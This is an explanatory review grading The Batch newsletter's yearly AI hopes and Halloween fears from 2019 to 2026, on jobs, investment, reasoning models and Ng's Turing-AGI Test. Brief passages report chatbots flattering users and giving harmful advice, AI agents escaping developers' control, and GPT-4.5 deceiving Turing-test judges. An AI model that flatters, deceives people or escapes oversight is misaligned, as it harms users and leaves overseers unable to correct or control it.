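# The Batch's New Year hopes and Halloween fears about AI, 2019 to 2026

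## What the two special issues are and how to judge them

The Batch is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI). DeepLearning.AI, an online education company in California, publishes it, and the company's head, computer scientist Andrew Ng, opens each issue with a signed letter. The newsletter runs two special issues a year. At New Year, researchers and executives from across the field each write a short piece about their hopes for the coming year. In late October, for Halloween, the newsletter's staff pick a handful of fears about AI and tell readers how worried to be. The first Halloween issue was number 11, in October 2019, and the first New Year issue was number 20, in January 2020. By December 2026 there were eight Halloween issues and seven New Year issues, and enough time had passed to check much of what they contain.

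### The publisher and its interests

DeepLearning.AI promises readers of The Batch "hype-free analysis" in *Stay Ahead in AI*, a notice on its community forum. The number of readers is hard to establish. In *Sign up for Data Points*, the company calls The Batch the AI newsletter with the most subscribers in the world but gives no number. Its better-known figure, over 7 million, is the number of people who have taken its courses.

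DeepLearning.AI makes money by teaching people to build with AI, and it uses the newsletter to sell its products. Ng's letter in The Batch's *Monsters of AI* (2025), that year's Halloween issue, is nearly all about the launch of a paid membership called DeepLearning.AI Pro. Course videos stayed free, but members pay for hands-on labs, practice questions and certificates across more than 150 programs. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) advertises tickets to the company's developer conference, AI Dev, with a 20 percent discount for readers.

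These interests matter when weighing the newsletter's judgments, though they do not make those judgments wrong. Ng himself has argued more than once that people who warn of AI catastrophe gain money or attention from doing so. If that argument is persuasive, it also applies to a company whose sales depend on enthusiasm for AI.

### How a Halloween item works

A Halloween item now has four parts. "The fear" states the worry in its strongest form. "Horror stories" lists events that seem to support it. "How scared should you be" gives the staff's verdict, and "Facing the fear" offers advice.

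"AI Turns Deadly", a short item in The Batch's 2023 issue, *Feel the Fear!*, has all four. It concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The fear is that someone asks an innocent question about food or health and gets a fatal answer. Three horror stories follow. AI-generated guides to edible plants, sold on Amazon, encouraged readers to gather poisonous mushrooms. A New Zealand supermarket chain's recipe chatbot produced a recipe for lethal chloramine gas when a user asked what to do with water, ammonia and bleach. The National Eating Disorder Association withdrew its chatbot after users reported harmful advice, including advice to a person with anorexia to keep losing weight.

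The staff's conclusion is reassuring, though it doesn't quite answer the question they posed. They wrote that models are becoming safer as researchers develop ways to align them with human preferences. The methods they named were training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training a model to follow a written set of principles, and improving the training data. They added that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, had committed to prioritizing safety research and sharing information with independent researchers. They ended by saying that the technology is still experimental, and that anyone who builds a mental-health or recipe chatbot for the public has a special responsibility to plan for dangerous uses.

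The verdicts are harder to collect because the format took years to settle. The staff asked "How scared should you be" about every fear in The Batch's *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis* (2019) and *Halloween Special! Skeletons in the AI Closet* (2020). In *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI* (2021) and *Happy Halloween!* (2022), they replaced the question with a different heading for each fear, such as "Panopticon now?" or "Gas masks", and the text below it often gives more evidence instead of a judgment. The question returned for two of the five fears in 2023 and for all five in *Trick or treat!* (2024). For 2021 through 2023, the verdict often has to come from the closing advice.

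Ng's letter is separate from the items, which carry no byline. For the first four years the letter was mostly jokes. The 2020 letter, for example, is a mock glossary in which a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, is "where random witches live". In 2023 and 2024 Ng used the letter to argue against warnings of human extinction. The letters and the items are sometimes in tension, so it would be a mistake to read the staff's verdicts as Ng's, or the reverse. In 2022 the staff described how researchers had used a drug-discovery model to design poisons and obtained 40,000 toxic compounds in six hours. The staff found it hard to avoid the conclusion that the safest course is to evaluate all new models and restrict the dangerous ones. A year later Ng's letter attacked proposals to make governments license large models.

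### How a New Year issue works

The New Year issue consists of a short introduction by the staff, a letter from Ng, and signed pieces by outside contributors. Nine people contributed to The Batch's *Hopes for AI in 2020* (2020), and six to The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026). Notes after the 2026 pieces place the six at IBM, Princeton, Microsoft, the Allen Institute for AI, the University of California San Diego, and the chipmaker AMD. Contributors are often prominent, such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote for The Batch's *New Year Wishes* (2021), and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who wrote for The Batch's *Hopes for 2023*.

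These pieces have no set format, and nobody answers them. A single hope may mix a forecast, a wish and some advice. Many contributors also hope for the success of what they already work on. In 2020 Anima Anandkumar, then at the chip company Nvidia, wanted more training in simulated environments and mentioned Nvidia's simulation platforms. In 2026 David Cox of IBM wanted open models to win and mentioned IBM's high score in a Stanford index of transparency. This is natural, since people tend to work on what they believe in, but it means a hope is usually an informed view from someone with a stake in the outcome.

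The table lists all fifteen issues. Its dates come from the 2025 email and from DeepLearning.AI's listings, such as The Batch (2019), The Batch (2020) and The Batch's *What Matters in AI Right Now*, which also lists the 2025 contributors. The names for 2022 and 2024 come from an archive of individual pieces, The Batch's *New Year*. A dash means the exact day or the title is uncertain.

| Issue | Date | Title | Subjects or contributors |
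|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween 2019 (no. 11) | Oct 30, 2019 | *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis* | Rogue AI; deepfakes; surveillance; biased data; job loss; collapse of funding |
| New Year 2020 (no. 20) | Jan 1, 2020 | *Hopes for AI in 2020* | Anima Anandkumar, Oren Etzioni, Chelsea Finn, Yann LeCun, Kai-Fu Lee, David Patterson, Richard Socher, Dawn Song, Zhi-Hua Zhou |
| Halloween 2020 (no. 63) | Oct 28, 2020 | *Halloween Special! Skeletons in the AI Closet* | Disinformation; national rivalries; cost of giant models; unfair outcomes; unexplainable models |
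| New Year 2021 (no. 72) | – | *New Year Wishes* | Fei-Fei Li, Harry Shum, Ayanna Howard, Ilya Sutskever, Matthew Mattina |
| Halloween 2021 (no. 115) | – | *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI* | Tech giants; autonomous weapons; flawed foundation models; surveillance in democracies; the end of human art |
| New Year 2022 | – | – | Matt Zeiler, Yale Song, Yoav Shoham, Chip Huyen and others |
| Halloween 2022 (no. 168) | – | *Happy Halloween!* | Machine sentience; chip shortage; hiring algorithms; chemical weapons; bots as coworkers |
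| New Year 2023 (no. 177) | – | *Hopes for 2023* | Yoshua Bengio, Been Kim, Douwe Kiela, Reza Zadeh, Alon Halevy |
| Halloween 2023 (no. 220) | – | *Feel the Fear!* | Dangerous advice; crime; loss of training data; job loss; hype |
| New Year 2024 | – | *Hopes for 2024* | Anastasis Germanidis, Sara Hooker, Percy Liang, Sasha Luccioni, Pelonomi Moiloa, Kevin Scott |
| Halloween 2024 (no. 273) | Oct 30, 2024 | *Trick or treat!* | Energy use; regulation; coders' jobs; leaked benchmark tests; synthetic data |
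| New Year 2025 | Jan 1, 2025 | *Happy New Year! Hopes For 2025* | Mustafa Suleyman, Audrey Tang, Albert Gu, Hanno Basse, Joseph Gonzalez, David Ding |
| Halloween 2025 (no. 325) | Oct 29, 2025 | *Monsters of AI* | Chatbots and delusions; investment bubble; shrinking web data; autonomous weapons |
| New Year 2026 | Jan 2, 2026 | *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* | Adji Bousso Dieng, David Cox, Tanmay Gupta, Juan M. Lavista Ferres, Sharon Zhou, Pengtao Xie |
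| Halloween 2026 | – | *Halloween 2026* | Runaway agents; AI tools that absorb or leak users' data; "Witch Hunts"; "the Mummy's Curse" |

### Terms that recur

The meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI) shifts more than that of any other term in the two series. In his 2026 New Year letter, Ng defined it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He complained that companies expecting AGI within a few quarters usually set a much lower bar, and proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" to hold them to the higher one. A judge designs several days of work for a test subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, who has a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The subject might train as a call-center operator, then take calls, receiving feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Because the judge reveals nothing in advance,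 developers cannot tune a system to the test the way they can tune one to a published benchmark. The staff's 2019 item on rogue AI, by contrast, conflated AGI with sentience and superhuman intelligence. Forecasts about AGI from different years may therefore concern different things.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using software and the internet. In the same New Year issue, Tanmay Gupta of the Allen Institute for AI explained how agents differ from earlier predictive models, which turn one input into one output, such as a picture into a caption. An agent takes a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation in which the agent must choose the next. Gupta's example was programming, where models once completed single lines and now search a codebase, run tests and return a working solution.

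The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run or modify it. Cox argued that this falls short of real openness, since some developers released models without disclosing the training data or methods, and capped the revenue that others could earn from them. Ng's letters often defend "open source" models, including many that are only open-weight.

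Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Ng rejects this idea, and in *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (The Batch, September 2026) he still called the theories behind it science fiction. Loss of control is broader and covers any situation in which AI systems act against their developers' intent and nobody can readily stop or correct them, including small-scale cases that don't threaten humanity.

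### The scoring rule

A hope gets a score only if it contains something that can be checked, and a hope without a score doesn't count as a failure. For example, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a checkable prediction in 2020 when he said he expected self-supervised methods, which learn by predicting hidden parts of their data, to learn features of video and images that year. Zhi-Hua Zhou's wish in the same issue for more thinking and discussion about misuse was sensible, but it can't be checked.

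Each fear gets two scores, one for the fear itself and one for the staff's verdict on it. A single score would hide the staff's mistake if a fear came true after they had told readers not to worry. The verdict scores well if its advice, to worry or to relax, fits what followed.

There are four grades. "Borne out" means what the text describes had largely happened by December 2026. "Partly borne out" means it had happened on a smaller scale, later, or in a different form. "Not borne out" means it had not happened, or the opposite had. "Too vague to score" means no event could settle the matter. The 2019 verdict on surveillance gets this last grade because the staff told readers they were probably being watched, but left it as "an open question" whether this was sinister or efficient.

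The 2023 item on dangerous advice illustrates the rule. Two years later the staff returned to harmful chatbots in The Batch's *Monsters of AI*, the web version of the 2025 issue. By then a woman had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT told her son to stop taking his medication, and the families of two teenage boys who killed themselves had sued chatbot companies. These are allegations, and they mostly concern long, intimate conversations rather than an innocent question about mushrooms. Both the fear and the verdict from 2023 are partly borne out. The staff still thought in 2025 that such cases had affected very few people "as far as anyone knows", which fits their earlier calm. But they also blamed the agreeableness that developers design into chatbots, and reported that OpenAI had withdrawn an update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Training on human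 preferences, which the 2023 item gave as one reason for reassurance, had not reliably prevented that.

The method has limits that grading cannot remove. None of the hopes or verdicts comes with a probability, so readers cannot tell a confident forecast from a hunch, or credit someone for being rightly unsure. Few have a deadline. The New Year pieces name a year, though a contributor who writes "in 2026" may mean the general trend more than the date. Most of the fears have no date, so "not borne out" can only mean "not so far". The staff also word each fear as a worst case. In 2019 the fear about work was that "huge populations will become jobless". A prediction that extreme can fail while a milder version comes true, which is another reason to examine the verdict closely.

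The editors also chose the subjects, and their choices affect any overall tally. In the 2025 issue, for example, the emailed introduction includes a question about "digital tricksters that pursue their own aims at our expense", but none of the four items that follow covers them. The web version replaces that question with one about autonomous weapons. A year later, the Halloween issue opened with AI agents that had escaped their developers' control.

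## The New Year hopes and what became of them

The seven New Year issues from 2020 to 2026 contain 44 signed hopes, not counting Ng's letters. The contributors disagree about methods, but most believe that AI will keep improving, that people can steer its benefits, and that those who build it should say what they want from it.

In The Batch's *Hopes for 2024*, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made the strongest case for continued progress. He thought AI was growing exponentially, but that people notice only when a major model such as GPT-4 comes out, every couple of years. In between, they get used to what they have and forget how fast the field is moving. He advised readers to start experimenting at once so they wouldn't be too far behind to benefit from the next model.

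Ng's letters mostly apply this outlook to readers' own careers. In 2020 he passed on his 101-year-old grandfather's view that curiosity is the key to a long life. In *Hopes for 2022* he recommended setting goals that people control, such as weekly hours of study, alongside goals that depend partly on luck. A year later he suggested planning a path to goals that take many years. In *Happy New Year! Hopes For 2025* he told readers to "Go build!" and described making a flash-card program for his children in a couple of hours with AI's help. He thought AI coding worked best for prototypes and helped less with large, critical systems.

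In his 2021 letter in The Batch, Ng wished for more working products and fewer stalled trials, for an AI community that didn't splinter into factions, and for a fair distribution of the wealth AI creates. Within three years the community had split over whether AI threatens human survival, and Ng had taken a side. His 2024 letter lists things he was confident would stay the same for a decade, including AI's need for good data and the persistence of poverty and climate change, though it is too early to judge whether he was right.

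### What the contributors hoped for

The table sorts the hopes by main subject. A few could sit in two rows.

| Main subject | Number | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| More capable or more useful AI | 18 | Kai-Fu Lee, Socher, Zhi-Hua Zhou (2020); Shum, Sutskever (2021); Efros, Huyen, Shoham, Yale Song (2022); Bengio, Halevy (2023); Germanidis, Scott (2024); Basse, Ding, Gonzalez, Suleyman (2025); Gupta (2026) |
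| Fairness, access and social effects | 12 | Etzioni, Dawn Song (2020); Howard, Fei-Fei Li (2021); Birhane, Zeiler (2022); Hooker, Luccioni (2024); Tang (2025); Cox, Lavista Ferres, Sharon Zhou (2026) |
| Cheaper or less data-hungry AI | 6 | LeCun, Patterson (2020); Mattina (2021); Zadeh (2023); Moiloa (2024); Gu (2025) |
| Robots and science | 5 | Anandkumar, Finn (2020); Burgard (2022); Dieng, Xie (2026) |
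| Caution, safety and understanding models | 3 | Kiela, Kim (2023); Liang (2024) |

Contributors who wrote about fairness and access were often the most specific about what was wrong. Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student in Dublin, had searched LAION-400M, a public collection of images and captions, and found that terms even remotely related to Black women returned pornography. In 2022 she hoped that such audits would become a normal, paid part of AI research. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face wanted developers to ask creators for consent, and noted that some of the workers who rate models' answers earn less than $2 an hour. Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere wanted better models for languages other than English, and pointed to Aya, a planned model covering 101 languages. Most of these hopes were for general progress rather than a specific target, so it is hard to judge whether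 they were fulfilled.

Six of the 44 discuss making AI safer or preventing its misuse, but only two make it a main subject. Douwe Kiela, formerly head of research at Hugging Face, asked in The Batch's 2023 issue for less hype and for more work on alignment, on tracing claims to their sources, and on what he called an "evaluation crisis". Percy Liang of Stanford wanted developers to disclose how they build their models, and described work on an industry standard for safety evaluations. The other four say less about safety. Zhi-Hua Zhou had one wish about misuse, Ilya Sutskever described training models on human feedback, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft wrote one sentence about the safety of agents, and Hanno Basse of Stability AI included a bullet point on safety. Under a looser definition, Ayanna Howard's 2021 proposal to train engineers in ethics would also count.

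None of the 44 raises the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. That includes Yoshua Bengio, who worried in his 2023 piece about overconfident mistakes in cars and medical diagnosis. But the editors asked for hopes, so the omission is weak evidence of what the contributors feared.

### One hope in full: models that reason

In December 2021 Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of the language-model company AI21 Labs, noted that GPT-3 and his own company's Jurassic-1, two of the best models at the time, could add one- and two-digit numbers but produced nonsense when asked for 1,123 plus 5,813. This didn't surprise him, because the models had only seen examples of addition, whereas people learn the principle. He argued that reasoning works on symbols that have meanings and rules, and that such symbols would not emerge from the statistics in a neural network. He expected researchers to build symbolic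 reasoning into the networks, producing models that would reason reliably and explain their answers, and he thought 2022 might be a pivotal year.

Bengio took up the same hope a year later. He doubted that larger models alone would close the gap with humans, who can learn a new video game quickly while a model needs a huge amount of play. His group was developing generative flow networks, which build a solution step by step, choosing each time which concept to add and how to connect it to the others.

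The method that worked, having the model write out intermediate steps, was simpler than either. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that large models solve more arithmetic problems when the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. OpenAI later trained o1, released in September 2024, to write out a long series of steps by default before answering. *New Year’s resolutions for (and by) AI in 2025*, a mock interview with "AI" in DeepLearning.AI's news briefing Data Points, noted that such models, known as reasoning models, cost more because they use more time and power per answer. It also joked that until recently AI couldn't count the letters in long words. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. That December, Data Points' *Readers’ highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part One* listed reasoning models first among the year's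 top stories.

Progress in 2026 was faster still. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In September OpenAI also disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A stronger internal model had generated the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to translate it into a formal language and verify it. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed so that memorized knowledge doesn't help, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in December 2026.

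Five years after Shoham's example, AI had gone from failing at four-digit addition to solving research-level mathematics problems. Shoham was right that models would learn to reason, and 2022 did turn out to be an important year. But he was mostly wrong about how they would learn, because the ability came largely from training ordinary neural networks to work in steps. Symbolic methods do help check formal proofs, and Faisal credits them with part of the gains on ARC. The explanations Shoham expected are also incomplete. In December 2025 a Data Points reader, Omar Ayoub, was still hoping that combining deep learning with symbolic logic would make models explainable.

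Bengio gets the same grade. He was right that the advance would need more than larger models. But it came after 2023 and by a different method, and models still need far more examples than people do.

### Ten hopes scored

These ten are among the easiest to check, so the grades don't represent all 44.

| Contributor and year | Hope or forecast | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2020 | Models learn features of images and video without labels | Google's SimCLR did so for images in February 2020; video took longer | Partly borne out |
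| Finn, 2020 | Robots generalize by learning from large shared datasets | Open X-Embodiment pooled data from many laboratories in October 2023 | Partly borne out |
| Sutskever, 2021 | Language models learn to handle images | OpenAI announced DALL·E in January 2021 | Borne out |
| Shoham, 2022 | Models gain reliable, explainable symbolic reasoning | Reasoning models from September 2024, mostly by other methods | Partly borne out |
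| Bengio, 2023 | Progress toward human-like reasoning | As above; models still learn inefficiently | Partly borne out |
| Moiloa, 2024 | Smaller models that learn from less data | Models shrank in 2024 but still needed vast data | Partly borne out |
| Ding, 2025 | Models generate video complete with sound | Google released Veo 3 in May 2025 | Borne out |
| Suleyman, 2025 | AI starts to act on users' behalf | Several general-purpose agents were on sale by December 2025 | Borne out |
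| Gonzalez, 2025 | Progress in training foundation models slows | Reasoning models set new records in 2025 | Not borne out |
| Dieng, 2026 | AI becomes a catalyst for scientific discovery | OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 | Partly borne out |

Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley professor, made the only forecast that was clearly wrong. He expected limits to scaling and rising costs to slow the progress of large models, and hoped for new products built on them. Those products appeared, but the models also improved a great deal. His forecast looks better if he meant only that the gains from making models larger were shrinking, which others in the field also thought.

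One of Sutskever's hopes came true fastest. OpenAI announced DALL·E, which makes images from written descriptions, six days after the issue appeared on December 30, 2020. He had also hoped that training on human feedback would produce models whose output nobody needs to check. The training method spread widely, but four years later Suleyman still called hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence, a "critical blocker" to adoption. He predicted that people would fuss about them less by the end of 2025.

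Suleyman's prediction about agents was better supported, though the early ones were uneven. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) tested four agents on everyday tasks, using versions available in December 2025. ChatGPT-Agent scored 0.626 and a rival, Genspark, scored 0.635. These scores fit his claim that AI would "start" to do things for people, but they leave plenty of room for mistakes.

Learning from less data is a recurring hope. Yann LeCun pointed out in 2020 that a person learns to drive in about 20 hours, while machines that learn by imitation need hundreds of thousands. In 2024 Pelonomi Moiloa, who runs the African AI company Lelapa AI, made a similar comparison with her co-founder's three-year-old son, who learned from one conversation that "truck" was a type of vehicle and not the name of one. She wanted models that would work in places with little data, electricity or computing equipment. The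 Batch's *Top AI Stories of 2024* included models getting smaller, but in the next New Year issue Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon noted that training still took trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, far more than a person needs. A year later Pengtao Xie wanted biomedical models that could adapt to new diseases with little retraining.

Contributors gave opposite advice on training robots. In 2020 Anima Anandkumar wanted more training in simulation, where a driving system can safely encounter thousands of rare accidents. Two years later the roboticist Wolfram Burgard hoped his colleagues would shut down their simulators for a year and train robots on practical tasks in the real world. Chelsea Finn's idea of pooling data from many robots was compatible with both and turned out to be a good one, though it took almost four years to be tried on a large scale.

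Adji Bousso Dieng's hope is harder to grade. She argued that current models mostly reproduce what is common in their training data, whereas discoveries are rare by nature. She wanted researchers to reward models for the diversity of what they find, and her laboratory had used such a measure to search for materials that capture carbon dioxide. The Navier–Stokes proof supports her hope, but it is a mathematical result and doesn't show that her method was what models had lacked.

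### The Turing-AGI Test

Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test to settle whether a company has achieved AGI. A judge secretly prepares several days of computer work, and an AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng compares the test subject to a remote worker without a webcam.

Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, instead measures whether a judge chatting by text can tell a machine from a person. The machine passes if the judge can't. Ng objected that this rewards deception. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. More recent evidence supports him. Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, described a study published that May in which judges took GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 percent of the time. The models did better when the researchers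 told them to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants. When the study was published, GPT-4.5 was well behind the best models.

Ng kept one part of Turing's design, the judge's freedom to ask for anything, which published benchmarks lack. It is also unclear whether harder benchmarks for agents reflect the demands of human work, according to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which recommended covering more occupations and skills with more realistic tasks. Tanmay Gupta had already complained, in the same issue as Ng, that researchers spend years on convenient substitutes for the tasks people need done.

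Ng's proposal doesn't say how many jobs the AI must do, how many judges to use, or how to choose the human for comparison. An AI could pass as a call-center operator and fail as an accountant, so a single pass would fall well short of his own definition of AGI, which covers any intellectual task a human can do. In *The Batch: Turing-AGI Test*, a member of DeepLearning.AI's forum objected that any task a judge invents will combine familiar software and instructions, so an AI might pass by recombining patterns from its training without learning on the job. This objection matters much less for Ng's purpose, which is to find out whether machines can do the work, than for the question of whether they learn as people do. The forum member conceded that passing this way would still be "profoundly valuable".

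Nobody appears to have run the test by December 2026. The closest thing to it may be ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without telling it the goal. AGI Society reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. However, ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzles that take far less than several days of work.

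The hype that Ng hoped to deflate continued. In September 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Ng had warned in January that some executives were planning for AI more capable than "any likely reality" within a year or two. That warning looks weaker after 2026, when AI's results in mathematics exceeded what many enthusiasts had expected.

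### Self-interest and the readers' hopes

Many of the hopes seem to reflect what the contributors already work on. About half of the 44 hopes mention the contributor's own company, laboratory, investments or research. David Ding, whose company Udio generates music, hoped for video with soundtracks. Gonzalez, who expected the large models to slow down, had co-founded a company that builds agents on top of them.

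Yet working on something can also make a forecast better. Sutskever knew what OpenAI was about to announce, and Suleyman ran a team that was building AI to work alongside people in their browsers. Self-interest hurt forecasts more when contributors predicted which method would win. Shoham and Bengio both foresaw better reasoning and expected much of it to come from their own lines of research. Insiders' forecasts therefore deserve more trust on what is coming soon than on how it will come about. Some contributors also wrote against their apparent interests. Juan M. Lavista Ferres of Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, wrote that a take-home essay no longer proves who wrote it and that software for detecting AI text can't solve the problem. He recommended in-person exams and oral defenses.

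Readers' hopes offer a partial check, since most readers have less at stake. In The Batch's *What the AI Community Wants in 2023*, Ng summarized the answers he got on social media. People's top concerns included fairness, bias and regulation, and they also wanted more open sharing and more training in AI. For 2026, Data Points printed 18 readers' hopes in two parts, ending with *Readers’ highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part Two*. DeepLearning.AI's staff chose what to print, and its readers are hardly a cross-section of the public.

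Many of the 18 wanted modest improvements to tools they already used. Egzon Baruti asked for better memory, because models remember "not the right thing". Marsh Naicker wanted an open model under 10 gigabytes that runs offline. Ethan Flory hoped for an assistant that tells people when an email is good enough to send, instead of offering to improve it another 30 times. Sergio Bajo Navarro asked for assistants that really share the work, after mocking his own lofty opening sentence about climate change, health care and education as a perfect chatbot answer.

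Readers also wrote more about harm. Navarro expected criminals and other bad actors to use agents, another reader wanted AI to guard against cyberattacks, and Asha Makur wrote about deepfake scams and a suicide linked to ChatGPT. Jen Gennai was the only one of the 62 contributors and readers to mention a catastrophe. She saw a "non-zero risk" that an AI system would fail catastrophically in 2026, or that attackers would use one to do large-scale damage, and hoped that developers' precautions would hold.

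## The Halloween fears about work, money, data, energy, weapons and law

The Halloween issues of 2019 to 2025 cover 35 fears. Three concern rogue AI, conscious machines and chemical weapons. The other 32 are about more ordinary harms. The staff answer nearly all of these similarly, saying that the problem is real but that better engineering, sensible rules and new skills can manage it. Ng still held this view in September 2026, when he wrote in The Batch that he saw AI's problems as a sign of engineering work ahead, rather than "insurmountable barriers or the sky falling".

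Only four of the 21 fears from 2019 to 2022 are mainly about threats to AI research or the AI industry, such as a shortage of chips, compared with seven of the 14 from 2023 to 2025. Each of the first four Halloween issues had an item on bias, but none of the next three did.

### Jobs and coding

In 2019 The Batch saw "little reason to worry in the short term" about mass unemployment. The staff cited a 2017 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automation would replace fewer than 5 percent of the world's workers by 2030, though they warned that machines could take a third of the jobs in areas such as customer service. The 5 percent figure looks like a misreading of *A Future That Works* (2017), in which McKinsey said that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations. McKinsey's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, also from 2017, projected in its middle scenario that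 automation would take over about 15 percent of working hours by 2030.

Three years later, The Batch's *Happy Halloween! Neural Nets Awaken, Foundation Models Go Rogue* treated automated coworkers mostly as a joke. One company already sold "digital workers" for jobs such as insurance underwriting, each with an actor as its public face. The Batch's staff advised programming such bots to be late for a meeting occasionally.

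The Batch's 2023 issue, *Feel the Fear! AI Turns Deadly, Data Disappears, Criminals Clone Voices*, treated the subject more seriously. It reported Goldman Sachs's prediction that AI could put 300 million full-time jobs at risk, but argued that in many cases the threat to workers came from other workers who knew how to use AI. As evidence, it noted that 9 of 11 US occupations at risk of automation had grown between 2008 and 2018. This is weak evidence because the period ended four years before ChatGPT appeared.

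Nothing like mass joblessness had happened by December 2026, partly because most employers had barely started using AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. But young workers in exposed jobs may already be losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records up to mid-2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Other causes may explain part of the drop. Still, the finding fits poorly with the staff's advice that knowing how to use AI is the best protection, since young people are unlikely to be the group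 least willing to learn new tools.

The 2019 fear of huge jobless populations is therefore not borne out, but the verdict, which covered only the short term, is. The 2023 fear and verdict are both partly borne out.

In a separate item on programmers, The Batch (2024) predicted that AI would take over some coding tasks but not whole jobs. It said the tools were best at routine code and that, "for now", people would still specify what a program should do, work with colleagues and design software around business needs.

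The "routine" part of this was soon outdated. *TAI #209*, a June 2026 issue of the Towards AI newsletter, relays a report from the payment company Stripe that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 updated a 50-million-line codebase in one day. Stripe thought a team would have needed more than two months. By October, Latent Space's *Anthropic ends Coding Interviews* asked why anyone should write code to get a job, "since coding is solved".

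People still direct much of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The fear that programming jobs would vanish is partly borne out, since agents now do much of the work it described but programmers still have jobs. The staff's verdict is also partly borne out. They were right about who would make the decisions, and "for now" was a sensible hedge, but they badly underestimated how much of the programming AI would soon do.

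### Investment

Three of The Batch's Halloween issues covered the fear that AI funding would run out. In 2019, the fear was an "AI winter", a collapse in funding like those of the 1970s and late 1980s, when AI failed to meet expectations. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, and the staff saw little sign of a collapse. In 2023, they worried about hype, noting that ChatGPT had lost users through the second quarter and was expensive to run. They concluded that some investments would fail and many would pay off.

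So far, events have supported both verdicts and neither fear. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, but also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue.

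The fear of a bubble in The Batch's 2025 issue is harder to judge than the fear of an AI winter. A winter would follow from AI failing to deliver, and AI has delivered a great deal. A bubble can burst even if the technology works, if profits arrive too late for investors. The staff cited an estimate by the consultancy Bain that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its planned spending. They also cited a study of 51 past innovations, 37 of which had led to bubbles, and said most bubbles had not been calamitous. They thought a crash might be less likely to spread through the economy than earlier ones, and quoted Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who had called AI an industrial boom rather than a banking one.

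That reassurance looked weaker a year later, because much of the AI buildout is now financed with debt. Reuters (November 2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Linford (2026), in *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*, reported that the Nasdaq stock index fell 2.9 percent in late October after Amazon's quarterly capital spending passed $77 billion, more than twice its cash flow. Nvidia was discussing whether to guarantee a customer's loans.

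In Other News (2026), a weekly list of links, pointed to a slump in Chinese AI stocks. It also pointed to the view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that generative AI had not paid off financially for US companies outside the technology industry. Still, no general crash had happened by December 2026. The fear is not borne out, and the verdict is partly borne out.

The Batch's *Halloween Special! Skeletons in the AI Closet including Bias, Disinformation, Rivalries* had already raised the fear in 2020 that rising costs would leave only the richest organizations able to afford the best models. The staff replied that anyone willing to settle for less would pay much less, since the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard had fallen from $2,523 to $13 in a year. The fear has partly come true, because only a few companies can pay for the most advanced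 models. The staff were also right that people could pay much less for less capable models, as good older or smaller ones are now cheap or free.

### Training data and users' private work

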